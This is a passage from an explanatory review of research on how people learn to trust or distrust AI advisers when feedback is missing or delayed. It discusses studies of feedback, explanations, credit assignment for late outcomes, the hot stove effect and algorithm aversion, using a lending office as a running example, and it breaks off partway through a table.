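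This is partly because feedback made people's use of the advice more extreme. The share of estimates that went past the AI's figure rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%. Ahn and colleagues call these over-trust and under-trust, respectively. But going past the AI's figure can reduce the error as they measure it, which is the absolute distance between the estimate and the outcome (1 for a second date, 0 for none). If the AI is right that a couple has a 70% chance, a person who says 70% will be off by 0.42 on average, and a person who says 100% will be off by 0.30. In their data, the benefit of following advice kept growing until the weight of advice reached about 2.

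Ahn and colleagues also examined how the outcome for one couple affected reliance on the AI for the next. Among people with feedback, those who gave the AI more weight on one couple tended to do so on the next. The researchers interpret this as trust growing over time, although it could mean only that reliance carried over from case to case. Reliance fell after people learned that following the AI had moved them away from a better first estimate. Their errors on the next couple also increased, because the AI was usually the better forecaster. Neither the correlation nor the drop in reliance appeared among people without feedback.

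*When Algorithms Err* (2023) found that an error early in a person's experience with an algorithm caused a large, lasting drop in reliance, while a late error caused a smaller, temporary one.

People don't always judge an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than their own. In *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, Lin analysed 221,000 insulin dosing decisions by patients who could use an algorithm. Their use of the algorithm rose more after their own mistakes than it fell after the algorithm's. An insulin dose affects blood sugar within hours, so patients could learn fairly soon about both kinds of mistake. A loan officer who has to wait a year to see whether a borrower defaults gets neither kind of feedback in the meantime.

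### Explanations across 74 studies

More reliance doesn't necessarily mean better decisions, as the small gains in accuracy in the speed-dating experiments show. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone compared people working with an AI against whichever of the two did better alone. Across 74 studies, the combination did worse on average. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

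Berger and colleagues suspected that the studies had given people too little chance to learn. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice or outcome feedback. In their reanalysis, they separated the results with outcome feedback, which came from ten of the studies, from those without it. They measured performance with Hedges' $g$, which is the score of the human and AI together minus the score of the human or AI alone, whichever did better, divided by the standard deviation. For example, if the combination gets 75% right, the AI alone gets 78% right and the standard deviation is 10 points, $g$ is about −0.3.

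| Studies | Number of results | Estimated $g$ | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, no feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations, with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The clearest result is that explanations did not help without feedback. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can check whether the AI is trustworthy. A loan officer who reads a plausible reason for every recommendation but never sees whether the loans are repaid can't tell whether recommendations with plausible reasons are good ones.

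The positive result for explanations with feedback is much less certain, since its interval includes zero and its 24 results come from at most ten studies. When the AI gives explanations, the difference between having feedback and not having it is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

These comparisons are correlational, so studies with feedback may differ from the rest in other ways that affect performance. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis, adding each factor from the original meta-analysis in turn, and the direction of the results stayed the same in all 12 models. This check can't rule out differences that nobody recorded.

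The speed-dating experiments offer a stricter test, because Ahn and colleagues assigned both feedback and explanations at random. They found no sign that the two worked better together, for reliance or accuracy. They tested only one task and one style of explanation, and they measured people's errors, not whether people outperformed the AI. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that adding feedback will make harmful explanations helpful.

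The reanalysis may also understate what feedback can do. Only three of the ten studies with feedback examined how people's use of the AI changed with experience. The others reported averages over all cases, which combine people's first attempts with those they made after learning something. Berger and colleagues obtained case-by-case data for three studies and found that people gradually aligned with a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from.

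### When prompt feedback doesn't calibrate trust

Two experiments suggest that delay is not the only obstacle to calibrated trust, because people often fail to reach it even when they receive every outcome immediately.

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, gave 80 students a simulated quality-control job. The students judged from the length of bars in a picture whether a product was faulty, and an automated aid recommended that they pass or reject it. The aid was right 90% of the time for half the students and 70% of the time for the other half. Within each half, only some students learned after every decision whether they had been right.

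The researchers measured performance with $d'$, a measure of how well someone can tell faulty products from good ones. Half of the products were faulty, so a person who favours neither answer makes a share $\Phi(d'/2)$ of decisions correctly, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. On this conversion, students working alone were right about 81% of the time. With the better aid, they were right about 89% of the time if they received feedback and 84% if they did not. With the worse aid, both groups were right about 79% of the time. They would have done better to ignore the worse aid, but even the students who received feedback on 200 decisions didn't learn to do so.

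Feedback made students follow both aids more. That helped those with the better aid, although they still did slightly worse than if they had always obeyed it. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat the aid as a teammate, so they give its advice some weight even when it is poor and contribute their own judgement even when the aid is better than they are. Such a habit would not depend on how soon people learn the outcomes.

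Feedback did not significantly change the students' trust ratings, although the experiment's abstract reports that it increased trust. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust in the better aid was 3.4 with feedback and 3.3 without. For the worse aid, it was 2.1 with feedback and 2.4 without. The students trusted the better aid more than the worse one, whether or not they received feedback during the main task. They had probably learned the difference in training, when all of them received feedback on 80 cases with the aid. The experiment therefore compares people whose feedback continued with people whose feedback stopped, and it can't show how someone would trust an aid with no track record.

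Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, tested whether people notice when an automated assistant gets better or worse. They asked 80 online workers to judge whether each of 300 images contained more orange or more blue pixels. The assistant gave a recommendation, and the worker saw the correct answer after every image. For one group, the assistant's reliability rose from 50% to 100%, by 10 points every 50 images. For the other group, it fell from 100% to 50%. The workers rated their trust after every 10 images.

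Trust didn't follow reliability in either group. Workers whose assistant started out perfect trusted it more throughout than the other group trusted theirs, even at the end, when it was right only half the time and the other group's assistant was perfect. The simple updating rules described earlier would not produce this. Both assistants were right on 225 of the 300 images, so a Beta-Bernoulli count with the same starting belief would finish at the same level for both groups. A rule that gives more weight to recent outcomes would give higher trust to the assistant that had improved. The workers' ratings seem to have depended mainly on their first impression.

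The workers' performance rose and fell with the assistant's reliability, which suggests that they continued to follow its recommendations. Performance fell more steeply in the group that had started with a perfect assistant. Over-trust in an AI model that has deteriorated might look like this, even though these workers never had to wait for an outcome. However, every worker received feedback, so the experiment can't show whether trust would have been even less accurate without it. The paper also reports trust inconsistently, as stable in the results section but as declining in both groups in the discussion.

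Feedback may have worked better in the conversations about physics and logic because the difference people had to detect was larger. The adviser there was either always right or always wrong, and four outcomes were enough to tell which. In the pixel task, each step changed the number of errors in a block of 50 images by only five. Most changes in a real lending or hiring system will be closer to that size, and an office that received every outcome immediately could still miss them unless someone kept count.

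### From missing feedback to late feedback

The experiments that withhold all feedback are a good model for the part of a long wait before any outcome arrives. The lending office that waits 250 working days for each outcome spends its first year in that position. Its staff can judge the system only by their starting trust, how convincing its advice sounds and how often it agrees with them. People readily used such clues in the experiments, which lasted minutes or hours rather than a year of daily work.

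Experiments that compare prompt feedback with no feedback are less informative about reliance once the first outcomes arrive. The effect of late feedback may fall somewhere between the two, but the experiments don't show where. A month's delay might barely reduce the benefit of feedback, or a day's delay might eliminate it.

Late feedback could also be worse than none. In the earlier example, an AI system that was right 90% of the time appeared to be right only 69% of the time because its failures surfaced first. An officer who initially believed the system was right 80% of the time and saw no outcomes would be closer to the truth than one who believed that record. Late outcomes can also mislead people who connect them with the wrong decision or adviser. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) examines this problem.

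To measure the effect of delay itself, an experiment would have to randomly assign people to different waits, with the same AI and the same cases. It would also have to separate the effect of late evidence from the effect of having less evidence. Suppose one group learns each outcome immediately and another learns it 50 cases later. After 100 decisions, the first group has seen 100 outcomes and the second only 50, so the second group's trust might be less accurate simply because it has less evidence. It would be better to compare the second group after 100 decisions with the first group after 50, when both have seen the same 50 outcomes. If the second group's trust is still less accurate, people have learned less from the outcomes because they came late. The researchers would need to allow for the second group's extra practice at the task.

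Few if any experiments on AI advice seem to have assigned people to different waits in this way. The category-learning experiment described earlier compared immediate with delayed feedback, but its participants had no adviser whose reliability they had to judge.

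## Tracing a late outcome to the decision that caused it

When a borrower defaults a year after a bank approved the loan, the file may not show what went wrong. Suppose one AI system recommended the approval, another set the credit limit, and an officer raised the limit six months later. Any of these decisions could be at fault, or none. Psychologists and computer scientists use the term "credit assignment" for working out which earlier decision or adviser caused a later outcome. ("Credit" here includes blame and has nothing to do with loans.) An officer who blames the wrong system can end up with less accurate trust even though she knows the outcome, because she starts to doubt a system that did its job and keeps trusting the one that failed.

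### How credit fades with each decision

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, offers a simple rule for sharing out credit. The program keeps a fading memory of its recent choices, called an eligibility trace. When an outcome arrives, the program updates the value $Q$ of a choice it made $k$ steps earlier:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + a\,L^{k}\,(\text{outcome} - \text{expected outcome})$$

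This resembles the Rescorla–Wagner rule with learning rate $a$, but adds the factor $L^k$. $L$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly the memory fades. If the program made the same choice several times, the traces add up.

Suppose someone makes seven decisions before seeing a result, and $L$ is 0.7. The last decision has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.7, and the first 0.7⁶, or about 0.12. The last decision therefore gets 33% of the total credit and the first gets 4%, even if the first one caused the result.

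The rule can still identify the choice that matters if the same choices come up many times, because that choice will precede good results more consistently than the others do. But it doesn't work with a backlog like the lending office's, where 12,500 decisions separate each approval from its outcome. With $L$ at 0.7, the approval's weight would be practically zero. Raising $L$ to 0.99994 would give the approval half the weight of the latest decision, but each of the thousands of decisions in between would get more weight than the approval. The approval would get about one part in 18,000 of the credit.

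### One score for two AI advisers

Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied credit assignment with two AI advisers and a single result. Their 26 participants, all video game players, commanded one side in a simulated naval battle. Once a minute, they divided five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend, and the other how many should attack. A game lasted up to seven minutes, and participants saw their score, which depended on the damage to each carrier, only at the end. Each participant played six games after two practice rounds.

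The timing of defence mattered most, and the timing of attacks had a smaller effect. Players tended to score highest when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser's approach was to send several as soon as enemy aircraft arrived. A player who kept losing would usually have done better by changing how she defended and trusting the defence adviser less.

Instead, players who had attacked early and had a bad game often switched to attacking late, even if they kept the same defence. They were less likely to switch after a good game. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong part of their play and, to some extent, the wrong adviser.

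The players may have had a better reason for the switch than this suggests. Parakh and Feigh note that both tasks drew on the same five aircraft, so a player who thought she had too few defenders could delay her attack to keep some in reserve. They inferred what players blamed from how the players acted, and did not analyse the players' answers about each adviser's mistakes. They also identified the best strategy from the scores in these games, so a better one may exist.

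The statistical evidence is thin as well. Judging by its coefficients and standard errors, the main regression on attack timing used only 27 pairs of consecutive games. It also appears to include every pair, whether or not the player switched, which makes it a weak test of switching. A broader version that allowed some changes in defence used 47 pairs.

The experiment also can't show that delay caused the mistakes, because no group received immediate feedback on each decision. Players could see a running score during play, so the feedback wasn't entirely delayed. Because one score covered two advisers' work, players might have made the same mistakes even with prompt feedback.

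The design also shows how an outcome can mislead people about an adviser. Parakh and Feigh used fully trained AI advisers in the medium and hard games and poorly trained ones in the easy games. Scores were higher in the easy games, so a player who judged the advisers by results could easily have concluded that the worse ones were better. A lender could make the same mistake if it introduced a poor model during an economic boom. The researchers asked players after every game how much they trusted the adviser but did not analyse the ratings, so it isn't known whether players made this mistake.

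Parakh and Feigh cite research in which people tended to share responsibility for good outcomes with an AI, but blamed bad outcomes on either themselves or the AI. Which one they blamed varied.

### When other choices come in between

Simpler learning experiments can separate the effect of delay from the complications of a battle. Hirata, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *A State-Transition-Free Delayed-Feedback Task Elicits Heterogeneous Human Responses*, asked 40 students and researchers at Kyoto University to choose repeatedly between two shapes on a screen. There were three pairs of shapes, mixed together in an unpredictable order:

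| Pair | What happened |
|---|---|
| A or B | A earned a point immediately, and B earned nothing |
| C or D | Neither earned anything at the time, but C earned a point in a later E-or-F trial |
| E or F | The choice made no difference, and any point came from an earlier choice of C |

The delayed point arrived between one and five trials after the choice that earned it. Thirty-eight of the 40 people learned to choose A more than 80% of the time. But across the group, people chose C only 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce. Nine people met the researchers' standard for learning, choosing C at least eight times out of ten in two consecutive blocks. Some of them may have done so by chance, because eight others met the same standard for D, which never earned anything.

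Of the 40 participants, 26 also formed a significant preference for E or F, although neither affected the score. Hirata and colleagues suggest that when a point appeared, people credited it to the choice they had just made. This can't be the whole explanation, since only four of the 26 had earned significantly more points right after choosing their favourite.

Computer simulations suggest that the task was difficult but possible. A learner with an eligibility trace of $L$ = 0.5 learned to choose both A and C, while one with $L$ = 0.01 learned to choose only A. At the average delay of three trials, the first learner gives the choice of C one-eighth as much weight as the current choice, and the second gives it one-millionth as much.

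People did much better when they knew how the task worked. Hirata and colleagues told ten new participants that one shape would earn a delayed point, but not which one. All ten learned to choose C, compared with nine of the 40 earlier participants, and they typically took about 105 trials. Participants were not randomly assigned to the two groups, because the researchers recruited the second group later, but the difference is large. It suggests that people can learn from late outcomes if they know what to connect them with.

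People who know which choice caused a delayed outcome can still give some of the credit to other choices. In *Reward-Guided Learning with and without Causal Attribution*, Jocham, Brodersen and colleagues (2016) trained 30 participants on a task in which each earned reward came three seconds after the choice that caused it. Participants mostly credited the right choice. However, a reward also made them more likely to repeat whatever they had chosen just before it arrived, although they knew that choice was irrelevant. They also gave some credit to the option they had chosen most often over the previous 30 trials, even when another option had earned the reward.

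If people treat advisers in the same way, an AI system that advises on most of an office's cases will get credit for successes and blame for failures that it did not cause. Jocham and colleagues also gave people random rewards, shown in a different colour, and told them to ignore these rewards. People still made more choices when the random rewards were frequent. A run of good luck might make a loan officer more willing to follow an AI's recommendations.

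Even when people are told which decision led to an outcome, they seem to have some difficulty connecting the two. Witkowski, Rondot and colleagues (2025) had 20 people make choices that led to different gift cards (*Neural mechanisms of credit assignment for delayed outcomes during contingent learning*). In one condition, participants saw each result before choosing again. In the other, they made another choice first. The screen showed whether a result belonged to their latest or their previous choice. Overall, participants assigned credit correctly in both conditions, but they did so less precisely when another choice came in between. The difference was small and significant only in a one-sided test.

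### From seconds to months

Most experiments that vary the delay itself use delays of only a few seconds, and many of them study the brain. The striatum, which helps people learn from reward, is more active when feedback arrives almost immediately. The hippocampus, which is important for memory of events, plays a larger part after a delay of several seconds. *The Role of the N170 in Linking Stimuli to Feedback* describes evidence that people with Parkinson's disease, which damages the striatal system, had trouble learning from immediate feedback but not delayed feedback. People with amnesia, who probably had damage in and around the hippocampus, had trouble with delayed feedback but not immediate feedback.

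The division is probably a matter of degree. *Hippocampus and striatum show distinct contributions to longitudinal changes in value-based learning*, a study of children, found that striatum size was related to learning from both immediate and delayed feedback. *Motivational Biases in Go and Nogo Learning From Immediate Versus Delayed Feedback* also describes the two systems as partly separate but with shared mechanisms.

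A shift between brain systems doesn't necessarily reduce learning. In *Prediction-error-dependent processing of immediate and delayed positive feedback*, Weber and Bellebaum (2024) gave 20 people feedback after either one second or seven. Brain responses to the delayed feedback were weaker, but people learned about equally well. In *Action or Stimulus*, Albrecht, Ghio and Bellebaum (2026) tested the same two delays with 43 people and found no overall effect on accuracy. In both experiments, each result arrived before the next choice, so people couldn't credit it to a later one.

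In a motor-skill experiment described in *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, by contrast, people whose rewards came after six seconds stopped improving earlier and ended up performing worse than people who waited one second. The review warns against treating any number of seconds as a universal limit, because a delay does less harm when people know how long it will last.

A much longer experiment suggests that delay alone need not prevent learning. Zhang and Rottman (2023), in *Causal learning with delays up to 21 hours*, asked 200 people to work out whether an imaginary medicine affected their pain. Once a day for 16 days, a phone app showed them whether they had taken the medicine. It then showed them whether they were in pain, either immediately or about 3, 9 or 21 hours later. The medicine raised the chance of pain from 25% to 75% for half the participants and lowered it by the same amount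 for the other half.

People with longer waits made weaker predictions in the second half of the experiment. By the end, however, all four groups had learned the medicine's effect, and delay had no significant effect on three of the four final measures. The fourth measure tested people's memory of how often each combination had occurred, and there was weak evidence that longer waits made that memory worse.

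Zhang and Rottman's task was easier than most decisions at work because there was only one possible cause, the outcome came at a set time, and people wrote short stories to help them remember each event. Even in the 21-hour group, people saw each outcome before the next day's case began. In *The Influence of Delays in Real-Time Causal Learning*, Lagnado and Speekenbrink (2010) tried to separate the effect of the wait from the effect of what happens during it. People gave a cause lower ratings when other events were likely to come between it and its effect, and when the delay varied more, but not merely because the wait was longer.

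The number of decisions made during a wait may therefore be a better guide to how hard credit assignment is than the number of days. A committee that makes one decision a month and learns the result three weeks later is in a similar position to Zhang and Rottman's participants, but the lending office is not, because it makes 12,500 decisions in between.

The experiments with delays of seconds show that people tend to credit whatever came last, and that knowing the link helps. They don't show how much accuracy people lose after a month or a year. A year is more than 400 times as long as the longest delay Zhang and Rottman tested. Over a year, people forget why they made a decision, colleagues leave, and vendors replace models. No participants in these experiments judged how reliable an AI adviser was.

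### Correcting too often

A late outcome can also mislead people who have already acted to fix the problem. The psychologist Berndt Brehmer used simulated forest fires to study this in older research on dynamic control, in which each action changes the situation for the next. He distinguished three kinds of delay. Firefighters may take time to start on their chief's order, they may need time to bring the fire under control, and their report may come late. The chief can't tell these delays apart because in each case nothing seems to have changed. The distinction matters for a lender because faster reporting can shorten only the last kind.

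In the Beer Distribution Game, players manage stock in a simulated supply chain and have to wait for the goods they order. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, modelled their orders as

$$\text{order} = \text{expected sales} + b\,(S^{*} - S) + c\,(O^{*} - O)$$

Here $S$ is the current stock, $O$ is the amount already on order, and the starred terms are the levels the player wants. The weights $b$ and $c$ measure how strongly the player reacts to each gap. Players gave too little attention to $O$, so they kept reordering goods that were already on their way. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another dinner each time the waiter passes until the first one arrives. In an earlier experiment on investment in a simulated economy, a rule of this type explained on average 85% of the variance in people's decisions.

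The orders produced large swings in stock, but most players blamed outside events. They had made a credit assignment error about their own decisions.

A lending office could do the same with its reliance on AI. Suppose it sees too many defaults and starts to reject more of the loans its AI recommends. If defaults appear 50 working days after approval, loans from before the change will keep defaulting at the old rate for ten weeks. A manager who tightens the policy every week until the numbers improve will tighten it ten times before the first change can affect the default rate. By then, the office may be rejecting far more of the AI's recommendations than the AI's reliability warrants. When defaults fall, she may credit the latest change, although an earlier one caused the drop.

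People can get better at such tasks. Fu and Gonzalez found that performance in the beer game improved significantly with repeated practice. In *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments*, people managed simulated software projects, and those who received cognitive feedback, which explains how the parts of a task are related, did best. Outcome feedback alone had not improved performance in earlier studies of dynamic tasks, according to the paper. This work is relevant to how people cope with delayed effects, but it doesn't compare delays of different lengths.

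### What a decision record must hold

The lending office can't rely on memory to connect a default with one of 12,500 earlier decisions. At the time of each decision, it needs to record the AI's advice, the officer's own judgement, the final decision and the model version.

The record of each decision has to include the AI's advice, even if the loan officer rejected it. Suppose an office approves 1,000 loans. The AI recommended 800 of them, of which 80 defaulted, and the officer approved the other 200 against its advice, of which 60 defaulted. Borrowers repaid 90% of the loans the AI recommended, compared with 70% of those it advised against. If the record showed only the approvals and the 140 defaults, the AI would appear to have been right 86% of the time. If the AI reports a confidence level, the record should include that too, because its advice may be reliable only when its confidence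 is high.

The officer should enter her own judgement before she sees the AI's advice, because otherwise nobody can tell later whether the advice changed her mind. If she would have approved the loan anyway, the AI may have been wrong, but its advice did not cause the default. Calculating the weight of advice also requires numbers for her first judgement, the advice and her final decision. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) also distinguishes opinions from decisions, in a method that predicts whose opinion to trust in each case. That method assumes immediate, accurate feedback, so a lender would have to adapt it for late outcomes.

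In their game, Parakh and Feigh logged each adviser's recommendation, the player's action, the time she took and the final score. They did not log her first judgement, what she would have done without advice. So when a player defended too early, no one can tell from the data whether the defence adviser persuaded her or she had already planned to defend.

The office can use the model version to identify which system an outcome is about. In the earlier example of frequent updates, each outcome came from a model two versions older than the one in use. Without the version, the office would credit or blame the system it was using when the outcome arrived. This would be a harmful form of the error that Jocham and colleagues found over a few seconds.

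Later decisions about the same case also belong in the record. If an officer raised the borrower's credit limit after six months, the default might have more to do with the increase than with the original approval. Actions meant to prevent a bad outcome belong in the record too, such as the extra help an adviser gives a student the AI expects to drop out.

These details are hard to fill in after the outcome is known. The old model may no longer be available, and an officer who knows that a borrower defaulted may remember having had more doubts than she did. When the outcome arrives, the office should show it to her with the original entry, so that she doesn't have to guess which decision it belongs to. Parakh and Feigh similarly suggest interfaces that highlight what each decision contributed, but they did not test one. Hirata and colleagues' informed participants improved, which makes the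 idea plausible, but those participants learned the structure of the task and did not have a record of their choices.

A complete record shows which decisions came before an outcome, but not what would have happened if one of them had been different. To find out whether higher credit limits cause defaults, the office would have to compare loans that got an increase with similar loans that didn't, where the same model had given the same advice. It can do this only if its records of repaid loans are as detailed as its records of defaults.

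## Early errors, unseen outcomes and too little trust

An officer can use a decision record to correct her trust in an AI system only while she keeps using the system. If she gives up on it after a few bad results, she never sees the good ones that might have changed her mind. An officer who trusts the system too much keeps using it and sees its errors, so under-trust can last longer than over-trust.

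### The hot stove effect

*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark about a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoids cold ones too. People and organisations tend to repeat what has worked, so they drop options that at first look worse than they are. They then never get the information that would correct the mistake, as *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) explains.

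Suppose an AI tool is right 80% of the time and every user drops it at the first visible error. The chance of five right answers in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so 67% of users have left within five uses. After ten uses, 89% have left. Their own experience of the tool is also worse than its true record. A user who leaves after one use has seen it fail every time, and one who leaves after five has seen it succeed four times. For a tool with reliability $r$, the average success rate that users have seen when they leave is

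$$1 + \frac{1-r}{r}\,\ln(1-r)$$

which is 60% for this tool. A tool that is right 95% of the time would look 84% reliable to the people who gave up on it.

Few users are this strict, but the bias can arise even if they don't stop using the system altogether. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extends the theory to people who merely use an option less when they think it is worse. Suppose two loan officers use a system that is right 80% of the time, and each gives her starting belief as much weight as 10 observed cases. The first believes the system is right 95% of the time and uses it on all of her next 100 files. The second believes it is right 60% of the time and uses it on only 10. If the system is right on 80% of the files each officer uses it for, the first officer's estimate falls to 81%, close to the true rate, but the second's rises only to 70%.

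Outcome delay can weaken the effect. Denrell and March found that slower learning makes people more willing to persist with new and risky options, but also with bad ones. Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time, and a user learns each outcome 20 cases late and stops at the first error she sees. That error comes on average at the fifth case, and by the time she learns of it, she has used the tool on 20 more. If she follows those up, she will find that about 16 were right, which brings the tool's record to 20 out of 25. With prompt feedback, she would have stopped after about five cases. But if the tool had been right only 40% of the time, she would have accepted about 12 more wrong answers while she waited. The benefit also disappears if she stops checking outcomes once she stops using the tool, or if failures surface faster than successes.

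### How strongly people react to errors

Real users often react to errors less sharply than the example assumes. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

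A participant who expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration would have maximised her expected earnings by bidding 45, 35 or 25 cents, depending on which record she saw. The people who saw the best record bid furthest below the amount it justified. These low bids don't clearly prove under-trust, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability to do so, or may have disliked the risk. But extra errors lowered bids by much less than the difference in records alone would justify.

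Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, found that a cluster of confident errors could have a lasting effect on trust. For each of 60 questions, participants saw an AI's answer and stated confidence, judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned the truth. For one group, the AI gave five confident wrong answers in a row after the first ten questions. In the last 20 questions, this group judged the AI's answers correctly almost as often as people who had not seen those errors (90% against 92%), but still bet less (5.3 cents against 6.8). A single confident error had no significant effect.

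The hot stove effect can't explain this slow recovery, because participants kept seeing outcomes. But the bets measure trust in the AI only indirectly, since a low bet could also mean that a person doubted her own ability to judge its answers.

Some apparent reactions to errors reflect differences between people. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examined cases where the AI contradicted a belief the participant felt sure about and the participant barely changed it. These participants revised their beliefs in response to the next piece of advice 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% in other cases. When the analysis allowed for differences between participants, rounds and recommendations, the gap shrank to 0.7 percentage points and was no longer significant. People who dismiss one piece of advice may be more likely to dismiss the next.

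### Early and late errors

The Beta-Bernoulli count predicts that an early error should matter more at first. If an officer starts with a belief of 0.8 worth 10 cases, an error on the first case lowers the belief to 0.73. After 50 cases, 40 of them right, another error lowers it only to 0.79. But the order of outcomes doesn't affect the final count, so the extra effect of an early error should fade as more cases arrive.

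In *When Algorithms Err*, an early error reduced users' reliance on the algorithm for longer than a late error, which reduced it only briefly. But when users had more control over how to use the algorithm's predictions, the timing of the error no longer had a significant effect. This may be because users with more control can give the algorithm less weight without rejecting it completely, and so keep learning how good it is.

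Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, seem to have found the opposite. They asked 364 people to imagine they were either looking for military threats or protecting children from harmful images on social media. Each person saw an AI classify 14 images. Depending on the group, the AI either made no mistakes or flagged one harmless image as dangerous. This mistake was either severe or minor, and it came at the beginning, at the end or at a random point.

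Trust was lowest when a severe error came last, at 2.72 on a scale from 1 to 5. A minor error in the same position left trust at 3.35. The significant differences between individual groups were all in the military setting. The interaction between timing and severity was no longer significant (p = 0.08) when the researchers left out the groups that saw no errors, which weakens the evidence that the effect of an error's timing depends on its severity.

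The two results are compatible. Freel and colleagues asked about trust immediately after the last image. People who saw an early error had seen 13 correct classifications after it by then, while people who saw a late error had seen none after it. The late-error group's trust might have recovered with more cases, as reliance did after late errors in the 2023 experiments. Another difference is that Freel and colleagues measured trust, while the earlier work measured reliance.

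When outcomes are delayed, whether an error is early depends on when the user learns of it, not when the AI made it. A loan officer may use a system for months before she learns any outcomes, and the first ones are likely to be defaults. To her, these are early errors, even if the system has already made thousands of good recommendations whose outcomes are still unknown. Neither experiment compared different delays, so it isn't known whether an officer with months of practice would react to such errors as a new user does.

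### Whether people punish algorithms more than themselves

"Algorithm aversion" is the tendency to avoid an algorithm even though it performs better than the human alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, traced part of it to how people react to mistakes. In their first study, 361 people played a university admissions officer and predicted how well past business students had done compared with their classmates. Before the main task, some saw the results of their own forecasts for 15 students, some saw those of a statistical model, some saw both and some saw neither. Each person then chose whether to be paid based on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

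People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Across five studies, 741 people saw both the model's results and the human forecaster's. Of these, 610 saw the model do better, yet the group as a whole was among the least likely to choose it. Seeing the model's errors consistently lowered confidence in the model, but seeing the human's larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one of the four studies that tested this.

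Losing some confidence in the model may have been reasonable. In the first study, a forecast earned a dollar if it was within five percentiles of the student's true rank. Using the model would have earned participants $1.78 out of a possible $10, so its forecasts were that close only about 18% of the time. Anyone who had expected a sophisticated model to be accurate was right to think less of it. But participants' own forecasts would have earned only $1.38, so those who chose them over the model chose the less accurate option. To judge how much to rely on an AI, a person needs to know how good both the AI and the alternative are.

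The people who saw no results were in much the same position as users still waiting for outcomes, and they chose the model more often than those who saw its mistakes. In this experiment, feedback caused under-reliance. Dietvorst and colleagues could give this feedback immediately because they used past students. A real admissions officer would have had to wait until two years after graduation, because the measure of success included career progress up to that point.

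The insulin patients in Lin's study reacted the other way. Their own mistakes increased their use of the algorithm by more than the algorithm's mistakes reduced it. Lin reports that a controlled laboratory experiment reconciles the two findings. People judged the algorithm more harshly than themselves when they made a single decision, but judged themselves more harshly when they made repeated decisions. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants made one binding choice for all the remaining forecasts, whereas patients choose a dose repeatedly. A patient who returns to her own judgement soon sees how well it works and can change her mind.

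This explanation suggests that a long wait for outcomes could make repeated decisions more like a single one. A loan officer who abandons an AI system may process thousands of applications before she learns whether her own judgement is better than the system's. But Lin's two settings don't test this directly, because they differ in how often people decide, not in how long they wait.

Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, tested whether people become less reluctant to use an algorithm as they gain experience with it. In each of 40 rounds, 143 students predicted whether a share price would rise or fall, or let an algorithm decide. They knew the algorithm was right 70% of the time, and guessing would be right about half the time. Each correct forecast earned 50 cents. Students used the algorithm for 25.2% of decisions in the first five rounds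 and 51.1% in the last five. Most of the increase came in the first 20 rounds.

After each round, students saw how much they had earned and how much they would have earned by always using the algorithm. They therefore kept learning about the algorithm even when they rejected it, which removed the hot stove effect. Many real users don't get feedback on an algorithm they reject. The experiment had no group without feedback, so some of the change could have come from practice or boredom with making forecasts.

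Forty rounds also gave students much better evidence than five. Someone guessing at random has about a 36% chance of doing at least as well as this algorithm over five rounds, but only about a 4% chance over 40. Early luck could therefore have encouraged some students to trust their intuition, but it can't explain why almost half of the final decisions still went against the algorithm. Of the 143 students, 79 used the algorithm more in the last five rounds than in the first five, 17 used it less, and 47 showed no change.

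Some people keep using AI after serious errors because they value what it lets them do. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) describes an interview participant who relied on a chatbot to prepare for an investor meeting. The chatbot failed ten hours before the meeting, but she kept using it because she felt it helped her achieve more of her potential. Her continued use doesn't show that her trust was calibrated. People who gave up on AI after an error may also be less likely to appear in a study of AI use.

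### Outcomes that appear only for some decisions

An officer who keeps using the system can still under-trust it if her own decisions determine which outcomes she sees. Because of this selective feedback, she never learns whether the applicants she refused would have repaid. Similarly, a bail judge never learns whether the defendants she detained would have returned to court.

In a hypothetical example, a loan officer receives an AI's advice on 1,000 applications and makes the final decisions herself. All the approved loans have reached the end of their terms.

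| AI's advice | Officer's decision | Applications | Repaid | Defaulted |
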